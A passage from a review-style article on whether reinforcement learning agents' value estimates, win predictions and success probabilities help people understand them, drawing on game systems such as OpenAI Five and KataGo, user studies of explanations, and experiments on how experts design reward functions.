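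The stated confidence may also reflect little more than how long the agent has been working. In tests on recorded attempts, Hathidara compared it with a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output:

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
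| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The numbers are ROC-AUC scores, so 0.5 is chance. The simple predictor did better in two of the three environments. After adjusting for step number and length, the trained confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, so it contained information beyond those two factors. Most of that information seems to be about task difficulty. From its first step, the trained agent could recognize tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding whether to give it a task than for deciding when to stop an attempt and start again.

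## Observations of game-playing systems

Some of the largest reinforcement learning systems play games. The quantity they maximize often isn't the one people want to read, so several builders added a separate prediction of who will win. This worked even in very large training runs, but none of the builders tested whether it helps people understand the systems.

### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight until one team destroys the main building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero acts about 20,000 times. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a system built by the company OpenAI, beat the world champions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its training. They wanted to maximize the chance of winning, but the reward had many other terms, including these:

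| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 |
| Losing a life | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |

The reward function penalizes killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately, and the total reward would otherwise be too high. A reader who saw only the penalty would misjudge what the system was learning to do.

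The researchers then multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because more happens late in a game. They also subtracted the opponents' average reward from each player's reward and shared rewards among teammates, increasing the sharing during training.

The value estimate would be hard to interpret even if it included only the reward for winning. After the subtraction, that reward is 5 for a win and −5 for a loss. By the end of training, the discount reduced a reward 14 minutes away to 37% of its size. A value of 1.66 could therefore mean a 95% chance of winning a game that ends in 14 minutes or a 67% chance of winning one that ends immediately.

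Berner and colleagues modelled the extra rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantees don't apply. There is no known potential that a reader could add back to recover the value of winning.

In a smaller experiment, a version trained only on wins and losses learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, but it needed far more experience than the version trained with shaped rewards. Its values would have been easier to interpret, though its discount still cut the value of a guaranteed win 45 minutes away by about half.

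### Predictions from the hidden state

OpenAI Five's network carries information from one moment to the next in a memory called its hidden state. The researchers attached small networks that used this state to predict whether the team would win, how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end, and which enemy buildings each hero would soon help destroy.

The system learned from clips of about 30 seconds, most of which didn't include the end of the game. When a clip included the end, the win predictor's target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Otherwise, the target was the predictor's own estimate at the end of the clip. This is the same kind of undiscounted bootstrapping as in the P-table, with clips in place of single moves.

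The building predictions are discounted, so a hero who is certain to help destroy a tower in one minute gets a prediction of only about 0.61. Berner and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as calibrated probabilities.

The researchers kept the building and wealth predictors from changing the main network during training. The win predictor's training signal did reach the main network, for what they call historical reasons, but its weight was very small. They also list the win predictor among the outputs that the system didn't need for playing or training, so it seems unlikely to have had a large effect on the player.

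Some predictions also affected decisions directly. A scripted part of the system used the wealth prediction to decide which heroes should buy items for the team. The win predictor helped choose the heroes. The researchers used the first few frames of play to compute a win probability for each of the 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams that can be formed from 17 heroes. A program then picked heroes, assuming the opponents would also choose as well as possible. The shaped value would have been a poor substitute for the win probability, because it could favour heroes who collect a lot of gold over heroes who win.

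### A 95% chance after 18 minutes

In the first game of the finals, the human team killed several of OpenAI Five's heroes after about 5 minutes, and its predicted chance of victory dropped. After about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of the human team's heroes in a row and gathered its own for an attack, and the prediction reached 95%. OpenAI Five won 20 minutes later.

One win is weak evidence for the 95% estimate, since a win would also be unsurprising if the true chance had been 60%. Berner and colleagues say their training method gives the predictors "a degree of calibration and accuracy", but they don't quantify this.

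Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tested the building predictions on 1,000 games that the system played against itself. Predictions of its own team's attacks stopped improving fairly early in training, while predictions of enemy attacks improved until the end. They show win probability curves only for the first finals game. They replayed that game with networks from a second training run, whose curves gradually came to resemble the original. This suggests that the method produces consistent results, but two networks trained in the same way can make the same errors.

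The predictor learned from games in which OpenAI Five played both sides, so its percentage estimates the chance of winning against an equally good opponent. Before either side had picked any heroes, it gave one side a 54% chance. But OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, and still about 99% excluding games that people abandoned. A prediction near 50% can be correct for self-play but much too low against people, because the probability of winning a competitive game depends on the opponent's policy as well as the agent's.

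Raiman and colleagues also interpret the predictions as evidence that OpenAI Five planned its attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one case, the system predicted that two heroes would destroy a tower, then dropped the prediction when enemy heroes chased them away. This fits a change of plan, but a predictor could also learn from positions alone that heroes near a tower tend to attack it and retreating heroes don't. A comparison with a predictor that saw only the current game state would have helped separate the two explanations.

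### KataGo's utility

In the board game Go, the player with more points at the end wins, and the size of the lead doesn't matter. AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals, was trained only to win. Once it was safely ahead, it often gave points away, and observers at first thought these moves were mistakes.

The open-source program KataGo's objective also includes a term for points. Wu (2020) says in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that this is meant to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. The term is therefore mainly for the benefit of people, whereas the extra rewards in OpenAI Five were meant to help the system learn.

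KataGo chooses moves by looking ahead and averaging the following utility over the positions it examines:

U = u_win + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here u_win is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x is the final lead in points, x₀ is the lead the network predicts at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board, usually 19. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

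The arctangent makes each additional point count for less. With c = 0.4, finishing 5 points better than expected adds 0.07, finishing 50 points better adds 0.31, and no result can add more than 0.4. This encourages the program to pick up easy points without pursuing a huge but unlikely win.

Suppose KataGo has to choose between two moves. Ignoring uncertainty about the score, their utilities are:

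| Move | Chance of winning | Points above expectation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 97% | 0 | 0.94 |
| Larger lead | 96% | 5 | 0.99 |

KataGo chooses the second move, giving up one percentage point of winning chance for five more points on the board. If the only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a move's utility would be 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. Reading the second move's utility this way gives a 99% chance of winning instead of 96%. The same reading gives an impossible 106% for a certain win by 10 points more than expected.

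The utility doesn't reveal the score either, because x₀ is reset to KataGo's predicted score before every search. A certain win by 5 points and a certain win by 50 both have a utility of 1 if the predicted score was exactly right.

This is why the program shows the win rate and the score separately. Its network predicts the outcome and the score, and the search combines these predictions into a single utility with a known formula. The numbers people read are therefore close to the ones that determine the move, as in reward decomposition. OpenAI Five's win probability, by contrast, was a separate prediction that played no part in choosing moves.

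In the forum discussion *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, planned to keep the old score estimate in the program's utility even if KataGo reported a different one. The two estimates can differ because KataGo doesn't simply maximize points in self-play. A player who is behind may take risks that make the final loss larger than the current deficit.

A recent programming library for KataGo, *katago-analysis 0.1.2* on docs.rs, still has separate fields for win rate, score lead, the spread of the score, the score expected in self-play, and utility. KataGo remains in active development. Its website announced a stronger network in April 2026, and the analysis program KaTrain has since moved to KataGo 1.18.1.

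Predicting the score also seems to help the network learn. When Wu removed the predictions of the score and of who would own each point on the board in shorter training runs, the network took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu's explanation is that the ownership of each point shows which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas a lost game alone does not. The run without these predictions presumably also lacked the score term in the utility, so the comparison may not isolate their effect.

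### What Go players get from the score

In *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) argue that the score is easier for people to use than the win rate. Strong players already think about moves in points. The same one-point mistake might lower the win rate by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end.

They also describe a game in which a large handicap gives the weaker player an early lead. The lead shrinks move by move, but that player's win rate stays above 90% until the lead is gone, then collapses. Someone who watches only the win rate will blame the last small mistake, although many earlier ones also reduced the lead.

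A probability isn't always the easiest number to interpret. The non-experts in the robot study preferred probabilities to Q-values, but in Go, points are a better alternative to probabilities than Q-values are, because points are part of the game and players already know how to count them.

An average score can also mislead. If a player loses by 2 points in 80% of games and wins by 40 in the other 20% by capturing a large group, the average is a lead of 6.4 points, but the win rate is 20%. In *Score mean versus probability*, a forum thread started by Gomoto (2019), one player gave this warning to another who had switched to reading scores.

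Sometimes the two numbers together show a pattern that neither shows alone. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen examined an online game in which White played almost perfectly until the win rate reached 98%, at move 86. After that, White's moves were less precise, but the win rate stayed the same. Programs that optimize only for winning typically play like this, so Egri-Nagy and Törmänen suspected cheating, although they had no hard evidence.

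Their case rests on experience and examples. They didn't compare players who studied with the score against players who saw only the win rate, so the score could feel clearer without leading to better judgments.

### One curve for winning and points

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, derive both numbers from one curve. Their program, which plays on a small 9 × 9 board, estimates the chance of winning if the player received x bonus points:

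P(win with x bonus points) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(d + x)))

The network's estimates determine d, the current lead, and β, which measures how certain that lead is. Setting x to 0 gives the ordinary chance of winning. With a lead of 3 points, that chance is 82% if β is 0.5 and 99.8% if β is 2.

SAI defines the lead by the number of bonus points that would make the game even, so the lead and the win rate can't contradict each other. In the example with an average of +6.4, the player would need about 2 bonus points, so SAI should show a lead of about −2. But SAI's two-parameter curve can't show the small chance of a large capture.

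SAI learns the curve only from the winner of each game. Morandin and colleagues restarted some training games in the middle, with bonus points chosen to make the position even, so that the training data included results for many different handicaps. In earlier work on a 7 × 7 board, they couldn't get accurate estimates without this step.

SAI can also aim for a bigger win by evaluating positions as if its lead were smaller. At the most extreme setting, it treats every position as even. Playing White against the weakest opponent in the tests, it raised its average winning margin from 7.5 to 31.2 points and won almost as often as before. Against equally strong opponents, it won much less often. Because SAI learned its win-probability curve mostly from normal play, it probably overestimates its chance of winning when it plays this greedily.

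### Training on the score alone

A designer could avoid the problem by training on a reward that people can interpret. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Leela Zero Score* on the 9 × 9 Go board, with the final score difference as the only reward. The program's value was the expected score difference in points, and it also guided the program's moves.

The program learned to play sensibly but ended up about 1,500 rating points weaker than SAI, a gap at which it should win less than one game in 5,000. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, even though it was clearly ahead in several. In balanced positions, it often tried to increase its lead and lost as a result.

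Maximizing the average score encourages this kind of play. Suppose one move is certain to win by 1 point, and another is equally likely to win by 11 or lose by 5. The second move has the higher average, 3 points, but wins only half the time. If KataGo expected to win by 1 point, its utility on this board would be 1 for the safe move and about 0.03 for the gamble.

That may not explain the whole gap in strength. Training also stalled early, and making the network larger near the end didn't help. This was a single run, so a different setup might have done better.

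### SkyNet

A more recent system, *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), adds win prediction to MuZero, a method that learns a model of a game and uses it to search ahead. SkyNet plays Skyjo, a card game in which players try to finish with the lowest total while many of their cards are hidden face down. MuZero's original value estimate predicts a discounted return. SkyNet adds one output for each player's chance of finishing first and another for the players' final ranks. It also specifies whose point of view the network should take.

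SkyNet was weaker than the original method early in training but later overtook it. It won 36% of 1,000 games against the original after 125 rounds of training, 67% after 500 and 75% after 1,000. On average, it won 72% of its games against simple rule-based opponents, compared with 47% for the original.

Haile says that the win estimate "can be used" in planning alongside the value, but gives no rule for combining the two and says that SkyNet leaves the search algorithm unchanged. The improvement may therefore come from what the network learns by predicting the winner, rather than from using that prediction to choose moves.

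It may also come from the information about point of view. When Haile switched this input off in a trained network, the full version won 81% of games against the altered one. A network that has learned to rely on an input usually gets worse without it, so the test doesn't show how much the input helped during training. The test also didn't cover the winner output.

The accuracy of the winner output is uncertain too. Its training loss fell below 0.02. If that figure is an unscaled cross-entropy, the network typically gave the eventual winner a probability of about 98%. Random draws and hidden cards make that much certainty unjustified early in a game, so the network may have memorized the results of its training games. Haile doesn't report how well it predicts the results of new games.

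In earlier experiments, Haile subtracted a small penalty at every step to discourage very long games. Both versions often learned to end the game as fast as possible, whatever the result, so Haile removed the penalty. A win prediction might not have exposed this failure, because when both sides rush to finish, one still wins, and the predicted chance of winning can stay near 50% while play gets worse.

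## Studies with people who read explanations and design rewards

In one trial, people who knew little about machine learning much preferred success probabilities to Q-values, but the trial didn't test whether the probabilities helped them understand the robot better. Studies that measure understanding have mostly used other explanations, such as reward decomposition, with mixed results. Shaped rewards are also hard to design. In one study, more than half of the experts designed a reward that didn't express the task.

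### Rating Q-values and probabilities

For the 2022 trial mentioned in the introduction, Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They left out those who finished the survey in less than five minutes and analysed the answers of the other 183.

Each participant judged eight explanations, two for each of four scenarios: the island, the rooms, the sorting arm, and a real Nao robot walking through a copy of the rooms. Participants saw the robot before and after a move, then read a question such as "why did you move to the east?" and the robot's answer. Each answer was randomly assigned to give either a Q-value or a success probability, which came from the counting method or the logarithmic formula. Participants rated the answer's usefulness from 0 to 10.

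| Self-rated expertise in machine learning | People | Q-value | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 84 | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 8 to 10 | 22 | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Half of the explanations were contrastive, meaning they compared the robot's move with another it could have made. Non-experts rated these higher than explanations of a single move (2.50 against 1.38 for Q-values, and 7.88 against 7.25 for probabilities). Experts rated them slightly lower (7.26 against 7.41 for Q-values, and 8.15 against 8.58 for probabilities).

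The non-experts' preference for contrastive explanations makes sense, because a single Q-value means little without the values of the other moves. However, the comparison may not account for the whole preference, because the contrastive explanations were about different moves from the others. The robot's chosen move had an average success probability of 83% in the contrastive explanations and 78% in the others.

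### Problems with the comparison

The two kinds of answers differed in more than the number. Participants who read that moving east "has a 65.6% probability of reaching the green position" also learned where the robot was going, while those who read that it "has a Q-value of -0.411" did not. The paper doesn't mention explaining Q-values to participants. A third version with the goal but no number, such as "I moved east to get closer to the green position", would have helped show how much the percentage adds.

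The significance tests compare the average rating of each explanation with 5, the middle of the scale, instead of comparing the two conditions with each other. This hardly matters for the non-experts, whose ratings differed by 5.6 points. The experts' ratings differed by one point, which is only about two standard errors if each person counts as a single observation, so the evidence that they prefer probabilities is much weaker.

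It's also odd that the experts rated single Q-values so highly, since they should know how little such values explain. Some of them may have given high ratings to everything, including their own expertise.

The abstract reports that non-experts' ratings varied less for probabilities. But their standard deviation was 2.80 for probabilities and 2.49 for Q-values.

A bigger limitation is that participants rated how useful an explanation seemed without having to use it. They didn't predict the robot's next move or decide whether to let it continue. They also couldn't check the percentages, so they might have rated a wrong one just as highly. One probable example is the 55.1% chance of success given for the sorting arm, which seems to be a calculation error, as discussed earlier. Participants still rated that explanation well above 5. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure trust,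 and they planned to test comprehension in later work.

### Using a success rate to predict the outcome

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use success rates to judge a robot. The study recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks for a robot arm, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. Depending on the task, they saw the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, the same information about a similar task, or some combination of these. The estimates were real success rates from published tests. Participants said how confident they were that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of a success or a failure, chosen at random with the chance of success set to the real rate.

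Higher success rates made participants more confident and more willing to have the robot do the task at home. But when they saw the estimate, their confidence matched the outcome only 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so always predicting success should have been right slightly more often. This comparison is a little unfair to participants, because the researchers didn't ask them for a yes-or-no prediction and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

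Participants also showed signs of overconfidence. When they were most confident of success, the average success rate they had seen was only about 76%. People can overestimate a robot's chances even when they understand that a higher percentage is better.

Participants also wanted information that a success probability leaves out. About 71% found descriptions of failures on similar tasks useful, and some asked how fast the robot worked. In a smaller study of 14 people who watched a robot in person, one worried it might drop a can and damage a tiled floor.

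### Trials of reward decomposition

Researchers have tested reward decomposition more thoroughly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early trial in which 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each turn, the agent attacked an object in one of four areas of the map. One group saw only the game. A second also saw bars showing the agent's value estimates for six types of reward. A third saw the game with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the values, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps.

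At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target before they saw its choice and the explanation. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who saw the bars gave better descriptions on average than those who didn't. Of the three groups that saw explanations, only the one that saw both kinds scored significantly higher than the group that saw just the game.

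The explanations didn't consistently improve predictions. For three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. Some participants complained that they had too much information. When the agent chose a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

The bars did reveal a flaw in the value estimates, which predicted large penalties for harming friendly units even for many attacks on enemies. The penalties reflected random attacks during training, which the trained agent no longer made. Eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars. This is encouraging, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars missed the problem.

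#### Finding out what an agent prioritizes

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could tell which rewards mattered most to an agent. The analysis included 127 people who saw driving agents and 159 who saw agents playing Pac-Man. Some participants watched videos, while others saw still images with reward bars. The bars improved accuracy in both environments but made little difference to people's satisfaction with the explanations.

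One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With videos, participants identified its priorities correctly 18 to 26% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the scenes. With bars, this rose to 44 to 55%. Participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, so random guessing among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, since a chart of expected rewards comes close to giving the answer. The charted values may also be inaccurate, because the researchers trained the parts as in the hybrid reward architecture, which can count rewards that the agent can't collect together. Participants could therefore have identified an agent's priorities correctly from bars that predicted its rewards badly.

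In a later pair of studies, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined the bars with videos of what would have happened if a driving agent had taken its second-best action. They analysed answers from 115 people in the first study and 49 in the second. Participants again judged which rewards mattered more to each agent:

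| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos | 31% | – |
| Videos of the alternative action | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and videos of the alternative | 64% | 63% |

In the second study, participants used the last three kinds of explanation and ranked them. They were most accurate with the combination and least accurate with the videos of the alternative, but 53% ranked the combination last and 57% ranked the videos first. If the study had measured only preferences, as the trial with Q-values and probabilities did, its results would have favored the least effective of the three.

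### Identifying goals and finding faults

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with a harder test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. A hundred participants tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour at one moment in the game.

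| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but when they used it, they barely beat the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. Their confidence in an answer also poorly predicted whether it was correct.

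The second explanation splits the value estimate by time. It worked well for the agent that tried to lose a life, whose goal participants identified 50.5% of the time. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify its goal from the sign alone. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged only about 30%, even though their rewards were simple and unshaped. Participants were told what each agent was trying to do, but they still had to work out how often each goal would produce a reward.

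Other recent studies also use objective tests. *CausalXRL* (2026) asks participants to predict what will happen a few steps later in a strategy game, and *ReShap* (2026) asks them to work out an Atari agent's next action from a readable version of its policy. These studies test explanations of causes and policies, so they don't show whether a success probability helps people predict behaviour.

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), written or spoken explanations didn't improve people's immediate performance when they worked with an agent. With only 38 participants, mostly experienced gamers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

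For developers, an explanation is most useful if it helps them find and fix faults. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Olson and colleagues in which a Space Invaders agent couldn't see its own ship. After non-experts saw altered game images that would have changed the agent's action, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

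Rachum and colleagues propose a broader test in which an AI coding agent uses different explanation methods to repair broken agents. The score is the repaired agent's performance. Planned faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, and a penalty that leads an agent to stay near small treasures instead of crossing the map to a large one. Comparing Q-values with success probabilities should reveal faults like these. The paper has no results yet, and a method that helps a coding agent may not help a person.

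### How experts design rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who write reward functions and found that 22 had used trial and error to refine their most recent one.

The experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

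Booth and colleagues first trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by the task metric. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With one reward function, the agent stayed fed for an average of about 6 steps per attempt at a discount factor of 0.99 and 47 at 0.8. Changing the learning rate or the learning algorithm also reshuffled the rankings.

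#### Thirty experts

The researchers then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward function, learning algorithm and settings for the same task. Most were PhD students, and all had used or researched reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth course on it. They could have used the task metric itself as the reward, because all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% shaped the reward anyway.

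Of the 30 final reward functions, 16 (53%) failed to express the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Even an agent that learned such a reward perfectly would have scored lower on the task metric than it could have. Most of the mistakes appeared only when food and water were far apart. When they were in easier positions, 83% of the reward functions were correct.

One participant chose these rewards:

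| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

Each reward looks sensible on its own, but the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on almost every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty, and each step spent hungry and thirsty gives a reward of −1. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was on its own, while only about 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

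Potential-based shaping would have avoided this mistake. With a potential of 0.3 for not being thirsty, the agent gains about 0.3 when it drinks and loses about the same when it becomes thirsty again, so it can't gain extra reward by staying at the water. But participants could only set rewards for the current state, and potential-based shaping also depends on the previous state.

#### How serious is the overfitting?

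Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward to a particular algorithm or its settings. The 22 were those who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. The researchers tested every reward function each participant had tried with three standard algorithms. They counted the final choice as overfitted if an earlier one averaged at least 4 more fed steps per attempt with any of the three.

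In one case, an earlier reward function kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per attempt with one algorithm, while the final choice kept it fed for only 0.2. However, the researchers asked for the best combination of reward and algorithm, so participants had no reason to choose a reward that worked with all three algorithms. Because rankings changed so much between algorithms, many final choices would have failed this test even if they were right for the algorithm the participant had picked. The 68% is therefore better evidence that shaped rewards transfer badly than that the experts chose badly. The 53% is more worrying, because those rewards expressed the wrong task regardless of the algorithm.

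#### Keeping the task metric in view

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the second version and compare training runs using the first, which stays fixed. Participants tried about four reward functions each on average. Every change altered the meaning of the value estimates, but the number of steps on which the agent was fed meant the same thing throughout. In the survey, 15 practitioners had plotted a performance metric when they evaluated their rewards, while 6 had plotted the return from the reward they were changing.

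More than half of the participants in the experiment submitted a faulty reward, even though they could see the task metric plotted throughout training next to the return from their own reward. One likely reason is that each run used a single layout, chosen at random. Only four of the twelve layouts put food and water in opposite corners, so a designer could easily see good results without testing one of these harder layouts. Designers should check the task metric in all the situations that matter, including some not used to tune the reward.

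A possible aid for designers is to compare a reward with human judgments before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank several possible outcomes and check how often the reward ranks pairs of them in the same order. Without ties, their score is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order)/(all pairs)

Suppose a self-driving car gets a total reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of crashing then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked. If a person would rather leave the car parked than take that risk, but otherwise ranks the four options in the order of their rewards, five of the six pairs match and the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The designer can tell from the mismatch that the penalty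 for crashing is too small.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change this score if all the outcomes start from the same state or the same mix of states, because it shifts their expected returns by the same amount. The score can therefore reveal a change to the task without penalizing harmless shaping.

In a test on the food-and-water task, 11 practitioners selected reward functions that led to good policies 41% more often when they could see the score. They also found the work less demanding, and 82% preferred having the score to seeing the reward functions alone. These participants chose among existing rewards, which is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the research to people who tune rewards by hand in Lunar Lander.
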